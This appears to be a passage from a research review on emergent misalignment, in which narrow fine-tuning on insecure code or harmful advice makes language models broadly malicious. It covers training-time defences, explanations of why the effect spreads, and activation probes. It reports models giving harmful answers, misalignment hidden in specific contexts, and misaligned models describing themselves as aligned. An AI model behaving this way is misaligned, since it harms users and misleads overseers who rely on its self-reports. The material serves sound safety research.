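Under projection, the position along r no longer affects the loss, so the loss provides no gradient to change it. Adding 5 units supplies the shift needed for the training answers, so the weights can stay as they are. If 5 units are subtracted instead, the weights must produce 11 for later layers to receive 6, and the extra 5 units remain once the subtraction stops. A real model has thousands of other directions, which training can use when one is unavailable.

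### Projecting directions out

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. As Nadaf describes it, they first fine-tuned a model until it was misaligned and compared it with the original. This comparison gave them candidate directions, which were either principal components (the directions of greatest variation) or features of a sparse autoencoder. A person interpreted the candidates and chose which to remove. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning on the original model while projecting those directions out.

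On insecure code, the method reduced misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, although Nadaf notes that the reduction varied several-fold between models and between the two ways of finding directions. Removing the leading principal components without interpreting them also prevented misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task, so the choice of directions determined whether the narrow skill survived. Casademunt's team found that adding 100 benign answers to the training data worked as well, so a model can avoid the broad change without any intervention on its features.

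Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested a simpler version on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on insecure code while projecting a single misalignment direction, which they call a persona direction, out of a band of late layers. This cut misalignment by about two thirds, whereas projecting out a random direction hardly changed it. Among coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate was 0.8 to 2.0% across three training seeds, compared with 5.1 to 10.0% with random directions.

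The model trained without the persona direction wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent programs, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Removing this particular direction therefore reduced the narrow skill only slightly. However, the same paper reports 27.8% for an ordinary LoRA model. If the measures are the same, projecting out any direction, even a random one, made the model worse at the narrow task.

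### Adding the trait so that the weights need not learn it

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, come from the model's own answers. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to extract an "evil" vector. The model answers the same questions when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. A judge keeps only the questions on which both instructions worked. At each layer, the vector is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones. Nadaf's method used the same answer for both speakers, whereas here the answers differ, so the vector also reflects the content of the evil answers.

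Chen's team added such vectors during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four harmful datasets. They measured misalignment on general questions and on held-out questions from the training subject:

| Training data | General questions: ordinary training | With the evil vector | Training subject: ordinary training | With the evil vector |
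|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.08% | 51.60% | 51.28% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 1.00% | 22.73% | 3.93% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 0.17% | 51.73% | 29.67% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 1.75% | 16.83% | 6.17% |

For code, the broad behaviour almost disappeared and the narrow behaviour did not change, as expected if the vector acts specifically on the broad behaviour. For advice, the narrow behaviour also declined, by 43% in medicine and 83% in law. Giving harmful legal advice may itself express the trait that the vector supplies, in which case no intervention on that trait could completely separate the narrow behaviour from the broad behaviour. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison did not include a random vector.

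In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the evil vector with control vectors. They trained the same model on openly malicious answers, so their experiment is more about how a model acquires a trait than how a narrow lesson spreads. Ordinary training on the more extreme of their two datasets raised the average "evil" score to about 92 out of 100. Adding the evil vector at one layer during training held the score to 33, while a random vector of equal length left 98% of the increased expression and a sycophancy vector left 95%. The protection therefore depends on the vector's direction, not merely on disturbing the activations.

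They also measured the training signal, the direction in which changing the activation would reduce the loss. It pointed towards the evil vector in ordinary training, but away from it when the vector was added. At strengths that protect the model, the added vector can raise the loss. Overshooting would explain this. In the earlier example, adding 12 units gives later layers 13, which is further from 6 than the original 1, so the weights learn to move the activation down. The same mechanism could explain why adding the vector also reduced the trait in models that already had it. When the team forced the signal to point towards or away from the vector during training, the trait changed as predicted. But removing the part of the signal along the vector only weakened the protection, so it is not the whole mechanism.

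Suppression can considerably impair harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to use capitals. Without the vector, 99.4% of its text was in capitals, but with the vector at its usual strength this fell to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all malice but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals.

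Adding the evil vector causes a different problem in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector, but stayed at 66% when they added the vector at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength.

### Steering away can make misalignment worse

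Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a malicious direction during training had the opposite effect from projection. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B (full fine-tuning) on bad medical advice while steering the activations away from the persona direction. Once the steering was turned off, the misalignment rate averaged 49.7% over three seeds, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training. (The 51% that Nadaf cites comes from the first seed alone.) Steering with random vectors of equal size gave 15.5 to 19.4%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona direction raised the rate from 19.2% to 28.4%, while random vectors gave 12.0%.

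Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction by moving the model further along the direction, as in the example where the activation ends at 11. Subtracting a random direction does not cause this, which is indirect evidence that learning from the medical data uses the persona direction. When they ablated that model's own direction after training, misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction had no effect.

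Their two training-time results differ in the operation, the training data and the fine-tuning method. Projecting the direction out reduced misalignment after LoRA training on code, while steering away from it increased misalignment after full fine-tuning on medical advice. Nadaf attributes the reversal to the operation, but Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the data. They propose that the direction is a convenient shortcut for learning insecure code but part of a larger solution for learning bad medical advice. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on the medical data would help to decide between these explanations. For now, the operation looks more important, because Nadaf's projection also worked with advice data and Kaczér's team reduced misalignment on the same kind of data by adding a vector.

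### Penalising movement along a feature

Chen's team also tried penalising changes in the model's position along a trait direction during training. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model came to represent the trait "using alternative directions in the activation space". Kaczér and colleagues instead penalised movement in any direction, measured as the distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer. At the strength they selected, this penalty had almost no effect on misalignment.

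In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised a selected set of features instead. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on bad financial advice. From the features that rose or fell most, they kept those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They selected 20 of these using a ranking similar to the one Wang's team had used for features in GPT-4o.

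For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each answer token is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its current strength and z₀ its strength in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2 and training raises z to 5, the penalty is 9. If z falls to 1, the penalty is 0. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed. The total over the 20 features, multiplied by λ, is added to the ordinary loss.

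After one pass of ordinary training on the financial data, 40% of the model's answers to held-out general questions were misaligned. With the penalty weight λ at 1,000, the rate was 21%. With λ at 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of the incoherence came from layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach. When the researchers froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level.

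Penalising the same 20 features also worked when models were trained on other subjects. Averaged over six datasets, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only 4%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The narrow behaviour was itself harmful, so the penalised models still gave wrong advice or wrote vulnerable code, as they had been trained to do. Penalising random features, features chosen only because they had changed most, or the right features with their signs shuffled gave little or no protection.

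### Why misalignment came back

Those results come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations.

Misalignment might have returned because the features changed their meaning as the model changed. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but is only an indirect check. Later layers might instead have learned to produce misaligned answers without the penalised features, but misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers.

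The evidence best fits the remaining explanation, that the model had become misaligned through other directions at layer 20. While the model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared even though the later layers kept their new weights, so its source must already have been in the layer-20 activations. A second search found new features at that layer that could also steer misalignment. Penalising these as well as the original 20 features kept the misalignment rate lower during longer training.

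*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives another reason to distrust short runs. In its experiments, misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training early avoided it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. An intervention that only slows misalignment could therefore look like a complete defence in a short run.

A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions can also hide misalignment that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues found such misalignment after retraining on benign data and after adding prompts that make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. With preventative steering, Grant and colleagues found that most of the remaining malice disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so tests under a single prompt may not show how a model behaves under others.

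### The easiest route and the others

The penalised features may still have mattered, even though misalignment returned. Suppose training has to raise a score from 0 to 10, and the score is 2x + y, where x and y are positions along two directions. Gradient descent moves x twice as fast as y and stops at x = 4, y = 2. If researchers hold x at 0, training can still reach 10 by moving y alone. However, the score at first rises only a fifth as fast, and y has to move 10 units instead of 2.

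In this example, the model learns the task mostly through x in ordinary training, but it can also learn it through y. If researchers block x and y also makes the model malicious on other subjects, broad misalignment returns late in training. If y affects only the narrow task, the model learns the task and stays aligned. Blocking a feature therefore also tests whether the next easiest solution causes broad misalignment.

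When the features were suppressed in *BLOCK-EM* and in Chen's penalty experiment, the models learned another solution that also generalised broadly. They may have had a second, unrelated mechanism for malice. But an autoencoder can also divide one representation among many features, and the 20 that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised may have covered only part of it. In either case, a short list of features can identify an important cause without fully explaining it.

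There is evidence that a model can learn to write insecure code with little broader misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on identical data with a rank-32 adapter and with full fine-tuning. Misalignment averaged 3.4% with the adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, even though the fully fine-tuned model also learned to write insecure code. Full fine-tuning moved the model's activations slightly away from the persona direction, while the adapter moved them towards it. Among adapters, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

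One proposed explanation is that a small adapter uses the persona because it is an easy way to lower the loss, while a method with more freedom, such as full fine-tuning, can learn a solution for the code alone. Consistent with this, steering towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code before training but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. However, steering before training also reduced the loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of the initial benefit was not specific to insecure code.

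The proposal also has limits. The higher-rank adapters fitted the training data more closely, so rank was not the only thing that changed. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed no such pattern across ranks. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misalignment, so extra freedom does not always lead training to a narrow solution.

### Which results support a specific explanation?

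The strongest evidence that particular features cause narrow training to generalise broadly is the one-pass result in *BLOCK-EM*, because the models still gave bad advice and suppressing random features was less effective. The results for the projection in Qwen2.5-32B and the evil vector on insecure code also support this, but with smaller effects or weaker controls. The results for the evil vector on legal and security advice are less informative because much of the narrow behaviour disappeared too.

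Keeping the narrow skill does not quite show that a method blocks only the unwanted generalisation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a method that limits all generalisation will also look successful when the wanted behaviour is narrow. They therefore train on data with two traits that would both normally spread, in one case reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French. A selective method should produce a model that answers all kinds of questions in French without being misaligned.

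They compared several methods across nine such set-ups, four of which involved emergent misalignment. Preventative steering gave one of the better compromises among the existing methods. Concept ablation did worse on average, either suppressing less of the unwanted trait or losing more of the wanted one. This ranking is tentative because the results varied widely between set-ups and the confidence intervals were broad. They did not test the *BLOCK-EM* penalty, so it remains unclear whether that penalty specifically prevents malice from spreading or makes it harder for anything to spread.

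## Why does training settle on a broad change instead of a narrow one?

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine without changing its other behaviour. Because every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the data neither penalises this narrow change nor rewards harmful answers on other subjects. A narrowly harmful model and a broadly harmful one can have the same training loss, so the loss alone does not explain why training usually produces the broad one.

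Finding the features responsible for a broad change does not explain why training produced it instead of a narrow one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that persona vectors explain why training on insecure code pushes a model into a broadly "evil" persona, since these directions let the model easily select a persona. Such directions explain how a broad change is possible. But the model also represents whether a question concerns medicine, and training could have combined that representation with the persona direction to produce malice only on medical questions.

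### What the accounts predict

The inference account is that the training examples serve as evidence about their author. Someone who gives patients dangerous advice is probably careless or malicious in other matters too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the effect in the same way. If this is right, training on the same answers should generalise less when the prompt gives another reason for them.

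According to the accumulation account, breadth is a by-product of how training changes the weights. In one version, training will tend to find a general shift towards bad answers if that takes a smaller change in the weights than a shift confined to medicine. A narrowly harmful model should then end up further from its original weights than a broadly harmful one that has learned the medical examples equally well.

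Another version of this explanation is that features overlap. Researchers generally think that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, which they call superposition. The directions of these features can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one feature also strengthens others with similar directions. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding 5 units along one moves the activation 3 units along the other. If this version is right, misalignment should spread most to whatever the original model already represents similarly to the training examples.

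### A worked example of the size account

The following example is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose fine-tuning can change two weights, b and w, which both start at zero, and the shift towards bad answers on a prompt is

shift = b + w × m

Here m is how strongly the original model represents the prompt as medical. It is 0.5 on medical prompts and 0 on unrelated ones, so b affects every prompt and w affects only medical prompts. The training data require a shift of 4 on medical prompts, which many pairs of weights can provide:

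| Solution | b | w | Shift on medical prompts | Shift on unrelated prompts | b² + w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 64 |
| Fully general | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Smallest change | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.2 | 12.8 |

With the smallest change to the weights, 80% of the shift reaches unrelated prompts. Ordinary gradient descent arrives at this solution even without a penalty on weight size, because it moves b, the more effective weight, twice as far as w at every step.

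Adding examples in which the correct shift on unrelated prompts is zero forces b to 0 and w to 8. This narrow solution also fits the original examples, but its squared size is five times that of the smallest change that fits them, and training does not reach it without the extra examples.

In this example, the change would be narrower if the model represented the subject of a question more strongly. The share of the shift that reaches unrelated prompts is 1/(1 + m²), which is 80% when m is 0.5 and 20% when m is 2. The shift would also shrink gradually as questions became less related to medicine. A question about diet with m = 0.25 would shift by 3.6, between the values for medical and unrelated prompts.

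Real fine-tuning changes millions of weights or more, and the effects of those changes combine across layers, so the size of a weight change is only loosely related to its effect on behaviour. The usual optimisers also rescale the step for each weight, which in the example would move b and w equally, to about 2.67 each, and 67% of the shift would reach unrelated prompts. More seriously, the example treats "bad answers" as a single quantity. It can explain why a shift spreads from medical prompts to others, but it assumes that dangerous advice and praise for dictators lie on the same scale.

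### Training can reach a narrow solution with help

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo's team trained a model that was misaligned only on its training subject, which provides the comparison needed to test the size account. According to Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the team did this by adding a KL penalty, which increases the training loss as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the team's explanation, general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. This is the most direct support for the size account because it comes from comparing the broad and narrow solutions.

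The narrow solution was also hard to keep. Kaczér and colleagues report that a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general. The same happens in the worked example if some of the task remains to be learned. Suppose the model is at b = 0 and w = 8 when the extra examples are removed, and the medical data now require a shift of 4.5. Gradient descent raises b by 0.4 and w by 0.2, so 80% of the additional shift again applies to every prompt. Real training rarely brings the loss to zero, so some pressure toward the broad change usually remains.

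A KL penalty can also interfere with learning the narrow task. When Kaczér and colleagues added one while training a model on bad medical advice, general misalignment fell from 19.8% to 1.6%, but the rate of bad answers to medical questions also fell, from 51.7% to 35.8%. Their penalty compared the new and original models on the training examples themselves, so it directly discouraged the bad advice.

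They had more success with additional data, which is the real counterpart of the extra examples above. They mixed in ordinary instructions with good answers, equal to 5% of the harmful data. To choose them, they looked for answers that were much less probable under already misaligned models than under the original one:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under original model) / (loss under original model + ε)

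The small constant ε stops a very low original loss from inflating the score. The misaligned models used for scoring had never trained on the harmful dataset under test. The team also left out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. The table gives the misalignment rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Harmful data | General questions: harmful data only | With 5% selected good answers | Training subject: harmful data only | With 5% selected good answers |
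|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

The narrow behaviour persisted in all four cases, although each figure comes from a single run. The LoRA adapters were the same size with and without the good answers, so limited capacity cannot explain why training normally produces a broad change. The team did not compare the sizes of the weight changes, so the result is consistent with the size account but does not test it.

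### A search for narrow solutions without extra data

Training might sometimes reach a narrow solution by itself if it took a different path. Yuchen Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, after examining how misalignment relates to the training loss. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 on data including insecure code and bad medical, financial and car-maintenance advice.

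In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. In some runs, such as Phi-4's run on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. A dataset may therefore appear especially dangerous only because the model has learned it more thoroughly.

Zhang's team also built two chemistry datasets from answers people had posted on a question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Wang's and Vetter's teams saw little coherent misalignment after training on human-written text, but Zhang's team mainly used average alignment and harmlessness scores, which may reflect milder changes.

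For the search, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with two families of learning-rate schedule. One lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts. The other repeatedly raised and lowered it in one of three patterns, which might move training from one solution to another. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score.

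Most of that difference was probably noise from the small set of questions, so it is weak evidence of a better solution. It was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 usual prompts (eight questions in three formats), but only about 4 points on 200 general user questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful subjects. On the 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, meaning that runs that had learned the financial advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

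The size account predicts this failure. In the worked example, every gradient step points in the same direction, so changing the step size affects how quickly training reaches a solution but not which solution it reaches. Varying the step size is therefore a rather weak test, and Zhang's team accepts that the runs may have reached either one solution or several that all generalise broadly.

### Overlap inside the original model

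The same study contains more direct evidence for the overlap account. Zhang's team first tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They measured each question's activation along 150 random directions, squared these values and fitted a linear model to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the linear model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. Shuffling the scores removed this predictive power.

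Activations from the base model predicted the scores about as well as activations from the assistant model, so whatever makes a question vulnerable is partly present before assistant training. But different narrow datasets produced different patterns of scores across the questions, which the activations from before fine-tuning cannot explain alone. The predictor also needed the fine-tuned model's scores as training data, and it does not show which property of a question matters.

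The team then compared how fine-tuning moved the activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts:

activation shift = activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning

The researchers found the main directions in which the activation shifts caused by fine-tuning varied across training prompts. For each evaluation prompt, they tried to rebuild the shift from only the average training shift and these directions. With 128 directions, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual shifts at the last token of the prompt was about 0.7 to 0.9. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, 128 random directions would typically give about 0.16. At layer 32, adding only the average training shift to an evaluation prompt's original activation also moved it closer to its position after fine-tuning. This worked less reliably at layer 64, the last layer.

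Some evaluation prompts shifted more like the training prompts than others did. If the overlap account is right, these should be the ones that already resembled the training prompts. To check, the researchers measured how much of each evaluation prompt's original activation lay along the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32, this share accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the shift could be rebuilt, compared with 3% for random directions. The relationship was weaker at layer 64 (26%, compared with 4%) and when the researchers averaged over all prompt tokens at layer 32 (25%, compared with 9%).

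These measurements show that fine-tuning affects similar prompts in similar ways, and that the similarity exists before fine-tuning. They do not show that the shared shift makes the answers malicious. The team did not include a model trained on a deliberately harmless version of the data in this analysis, and any fine-tuning might produce the same overlap. The team also did not remove the shared shift to see whether misalignment fell.

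Minegishi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to harmful features in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Zhang's team reports that Minegishi's team examined how similar the training data, including the answers, are to a harmful direction, and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes the model's outputs towards harm. Some similarity is to be expected on any of the accounts, because the answers are themselves harmful. A stronger test would be to remove the training examples most similar to the harmful direction and see whether the retrained model generalises less.

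Paulo and colleagues ran a test of that kind, using gradients instead of feature directions. A gradient gives the change in the weights that would make an answer more probable. If a training example and a malicious answer to an unrelated question have similar gradients, learning the example should also make the malicious answer more likely. They scored each training example by this similarity. Their main method also corrected for the curvature of the loss, but cosine similarity alone did nearly as well.

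The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The researchers retrained the model 12 times for each choice. Removing the fifth that a separate safety classifier rated most harmful did not change the rate significantly.

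The scores predicted the effect of changing the data, so the overlap account does more than describe the finished model. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so an example's influence depends partly on how a particular model represents it. But the gradients came from a model that was already misaligned. Training on only the lowest-scoring fifth of the examples also reduced the rate of bad career advice, from about 95% to just under 80%, so some examples may cause less broad misalignment because the model learns less from them.

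*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* shows that a behaviour learned in narrow fine-tuning can generalise broadly even when it has no moral content. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind on a single combination of task and domain. The change spread to other domains, and less strongly to other tasks.

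The change also spread further for tasks the model had learned well. The researchers suggest that a well-learned task may use the same internal computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. They did not look for that computation inside the model, and they compared only six tasks. The model had no malicious author to infer, so a broad change does not always require inference about character.

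### The same answers under a different prompt

The best evidence for the inference account comes from changing the training prompts while keeping the answers the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating a task's scoring system, and on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. In all three cases, training with the instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in testing, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour.

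The effect depended on what the instruction meant. For insecure code, a description of a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded description that did not mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, the team taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Alice writes in capital letters and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

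On the inference account, the instruction explains the bad answers, so they are no longer evidence about how the assistant behaves by default. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation. They suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model globally. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches the idea mathematically. It assumes that the training signal sets the level a trait reaches, whatever the prompt, so the closer the instruction brings the model to that level, the less training has to change the weights.

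This argument holds even if the model infers nothing about an author. In the worked example, if an instruction supplied 3 of the 4 units, the weights would supply only 1. Unrelated prompts would then shift by 0.8 instead of 3.2 once the instruction was removed. The example only partly matches Tan and colleagues' results, because the medical shift would also fall to 1, whereas their models kept the narrow behaviour. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller Qwen model, a similar instruction halved general misalignment after training on bad medical advice, to 9.8%, but bad medical answers remained as common as before.

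Tan and colleagues measured answers and their probabilities, not activations, so their evidence for the inference account is behavioural. Nadaf tested the account with internal measurements, but the difference at the first training step was small and the experiments with more subjects were inconclusive.

### Breadth across prompts and across behaviours

Adding harmless examples to the training data can make a model behave well on ordinary questions without making its harmful behaviour narrow. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

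The harmless recipes had limited the malice to contexts related to fish and the sea, but in those contexts it still extended beyond poisoned recipes. The same thing happened when the team mixed 20% insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the model had to answer inside a code template. Kaczér and colleagues' mixed-data models may have the same weakness, because the general questions did not include cues from the harmful training data.

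The size and overlap accounts therefore explain why misalignment spreads across prompts better than they explain why so many kinds of bad behaviour appear together. They also have stronger internal evidence, from weights, activations and gradients. The inference account explains the combination more naturally, since careless or malicious authors tend to do several kinds of harm, but most of the evidence for it comes from model behaviour.

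These accounts may also describe the same process. If pre-training has given a model a feature that represents malicious authors, strengthening that feature could be the small weight change that makes many kinds of bad answer more likely. Researchers could test this by training narrow and broad solutions on insecure code, with and without a request that gives the code an innocent purpose. If the request works by changing what the code implies about its author, the broad solution's advantage of needing a smaller weight change should shrink or disappear.

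## Can measurements of activations predict where the broad behaviour appears?

If misalignment spreads mostly to prompts that the original model already represents much like the training data, activations recorded before fine-tuning should predict where it will appear. Developers could use these predictions to start testing with the prompts most likely to elicit misalignment, or to leave out the most damaging training examples. Inaccurate predictions would be evidence against the overlap account.

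### Training and testing a probe

The simplest tool for reading a property from activations is a linear probe. Researchers label a set of texts, for example as harmful or harmless answers, and record the model's activation h on each one. They then fit a vector w and a constant b so that

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the harmful answers and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The language model itself does not change. Because a probe can memorise its examples, researchers test it on answers that they left out of the fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, fit the probe on four of them and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test.

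A common measure of success is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

When harmful answers are rare, a probe with a high ROC AUC can still raise many false alarms. A probe with a ROC AUC of about 0.9 might catch 90% of harmful answers while wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones. If only 10 answers in 1,000 are harmful, it would flag 9 of them along with 99 harmless answers.

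A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on versions of a task in which a particular linguistic property could not help, and probes still recovered the property reliably.

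The probe may also have learned the labels by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check for this with control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorising. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model relies on a property by removing it from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's main task, much as an ablation does.

### Harmful answers and self-descriptions

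Weckauff and colleagues trained two probes on each of their six misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The first separated harmful from harmless answers. The second separated misaligned from aligned answers to questions in which the model had to describe itself. The input to both was the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

The harmful-behaviour probes reached a ROC AUC between 0.75 and 0.95, with the best results in layers 32 to 48 of 64. The self-assessment probes exceeded 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. The harmful-behaviour probes transferred between models in all 30 pairings, and the self-assessment probes transferred even better.

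These probes detect a harmful answer while the model is producing it, so they do not forecast anything. Every model also answered the same questions, so a probe could do fairly well on a new model by picking up on which questions tend to attract harmful answers. The self-assessment scores need even more caution, because the label depends on the word or number the model wrote and the probe reads activations from those same tokens. The probe may simply be detecting which word or number the model wrote.

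The models' self-descriptions often did not match their behaviour. The team gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when each model answered every question ten times, the security and legal models gave at least one harmful answer to 97% and 92% of the questions, about as many as the models that chose the misaligned description. The insecure-code model did so for 65%.

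A second test showed the same split. Each model chose between one of its own answers and an invented alternative, picking the one it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time, though it picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time. The split was similar but weaker in Llama 3.1 70B.

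Asking a model whether it is misaligned is therefore an unreliable check. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that models encode harmful behaviour and self-description separately, because the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular in every model and neither probe transferred reliably to the other task. But the directions were just as separate in models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so the separation can't explain why only some models describe themselves accurately. Part of the separation may also come from the tasks, since giving advice and rating oneself produce very different text.

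### Distance from the training data

A real forecast has to use measurements made before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* does this with a single number for each prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts and record a middle-layer activation at the last token of each.
2. Average these activations to find the centre of the training data, c.
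3. Record the activation x for each test prompt in the same way, and calculate distance = 1 − cos(x, c).
4. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data, let it answer the test prompts, and have a judge model score each answer for evil from 0 to 100.
5. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into groups of at most 20, and calculate the rank correlation between distance and average evil score across the groups.

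If the centre is (3, 4), a prompt at (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 24/25 with it, so its distance is 0.04. A prompt at (4, −3) is perpendicular to the centre, so its distance is 1.

Li's team used 822 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. To ensure a harmful answer was possible, they kept only prompts to which a smaller model gave an evil answer when told to be evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and evil answers averaged −0.73, so closer prompts got more evil answers. Before the harmful training, the average was −0.07. Distance therefore predicts an effect of the training, not just which prompts get bad answers from any model.

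The correlation of −0.73 is for groups of prompts, and averaging 20 answers removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The team also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers gave similar results. However, the distance can be calculated without scores from the fine-tuned model, unlike the question-by-question predictions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.

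The choice of distance can change the sign of the correlation, as straight-line distance did for Gemma 3 trained on insecure code. Activations in that model differ much more in length than in direction, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. The judge is another source of error, since its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers.

An open-ended prompt leaves more room for a malicious answer than a request to translate a sentence, which might explain the result. To check, Li's team had a model rate how much freedom each prompt allowed. For insecure code, open-ended prompts were not noticeably closer to the training data, so open-endedness does not account for the trend. For medical, financial and sports advice, they were much closer, so the effects of distance and open-endedness are hard to separate. A better test would compare equally open-ended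 prompts at different distances from the training data.

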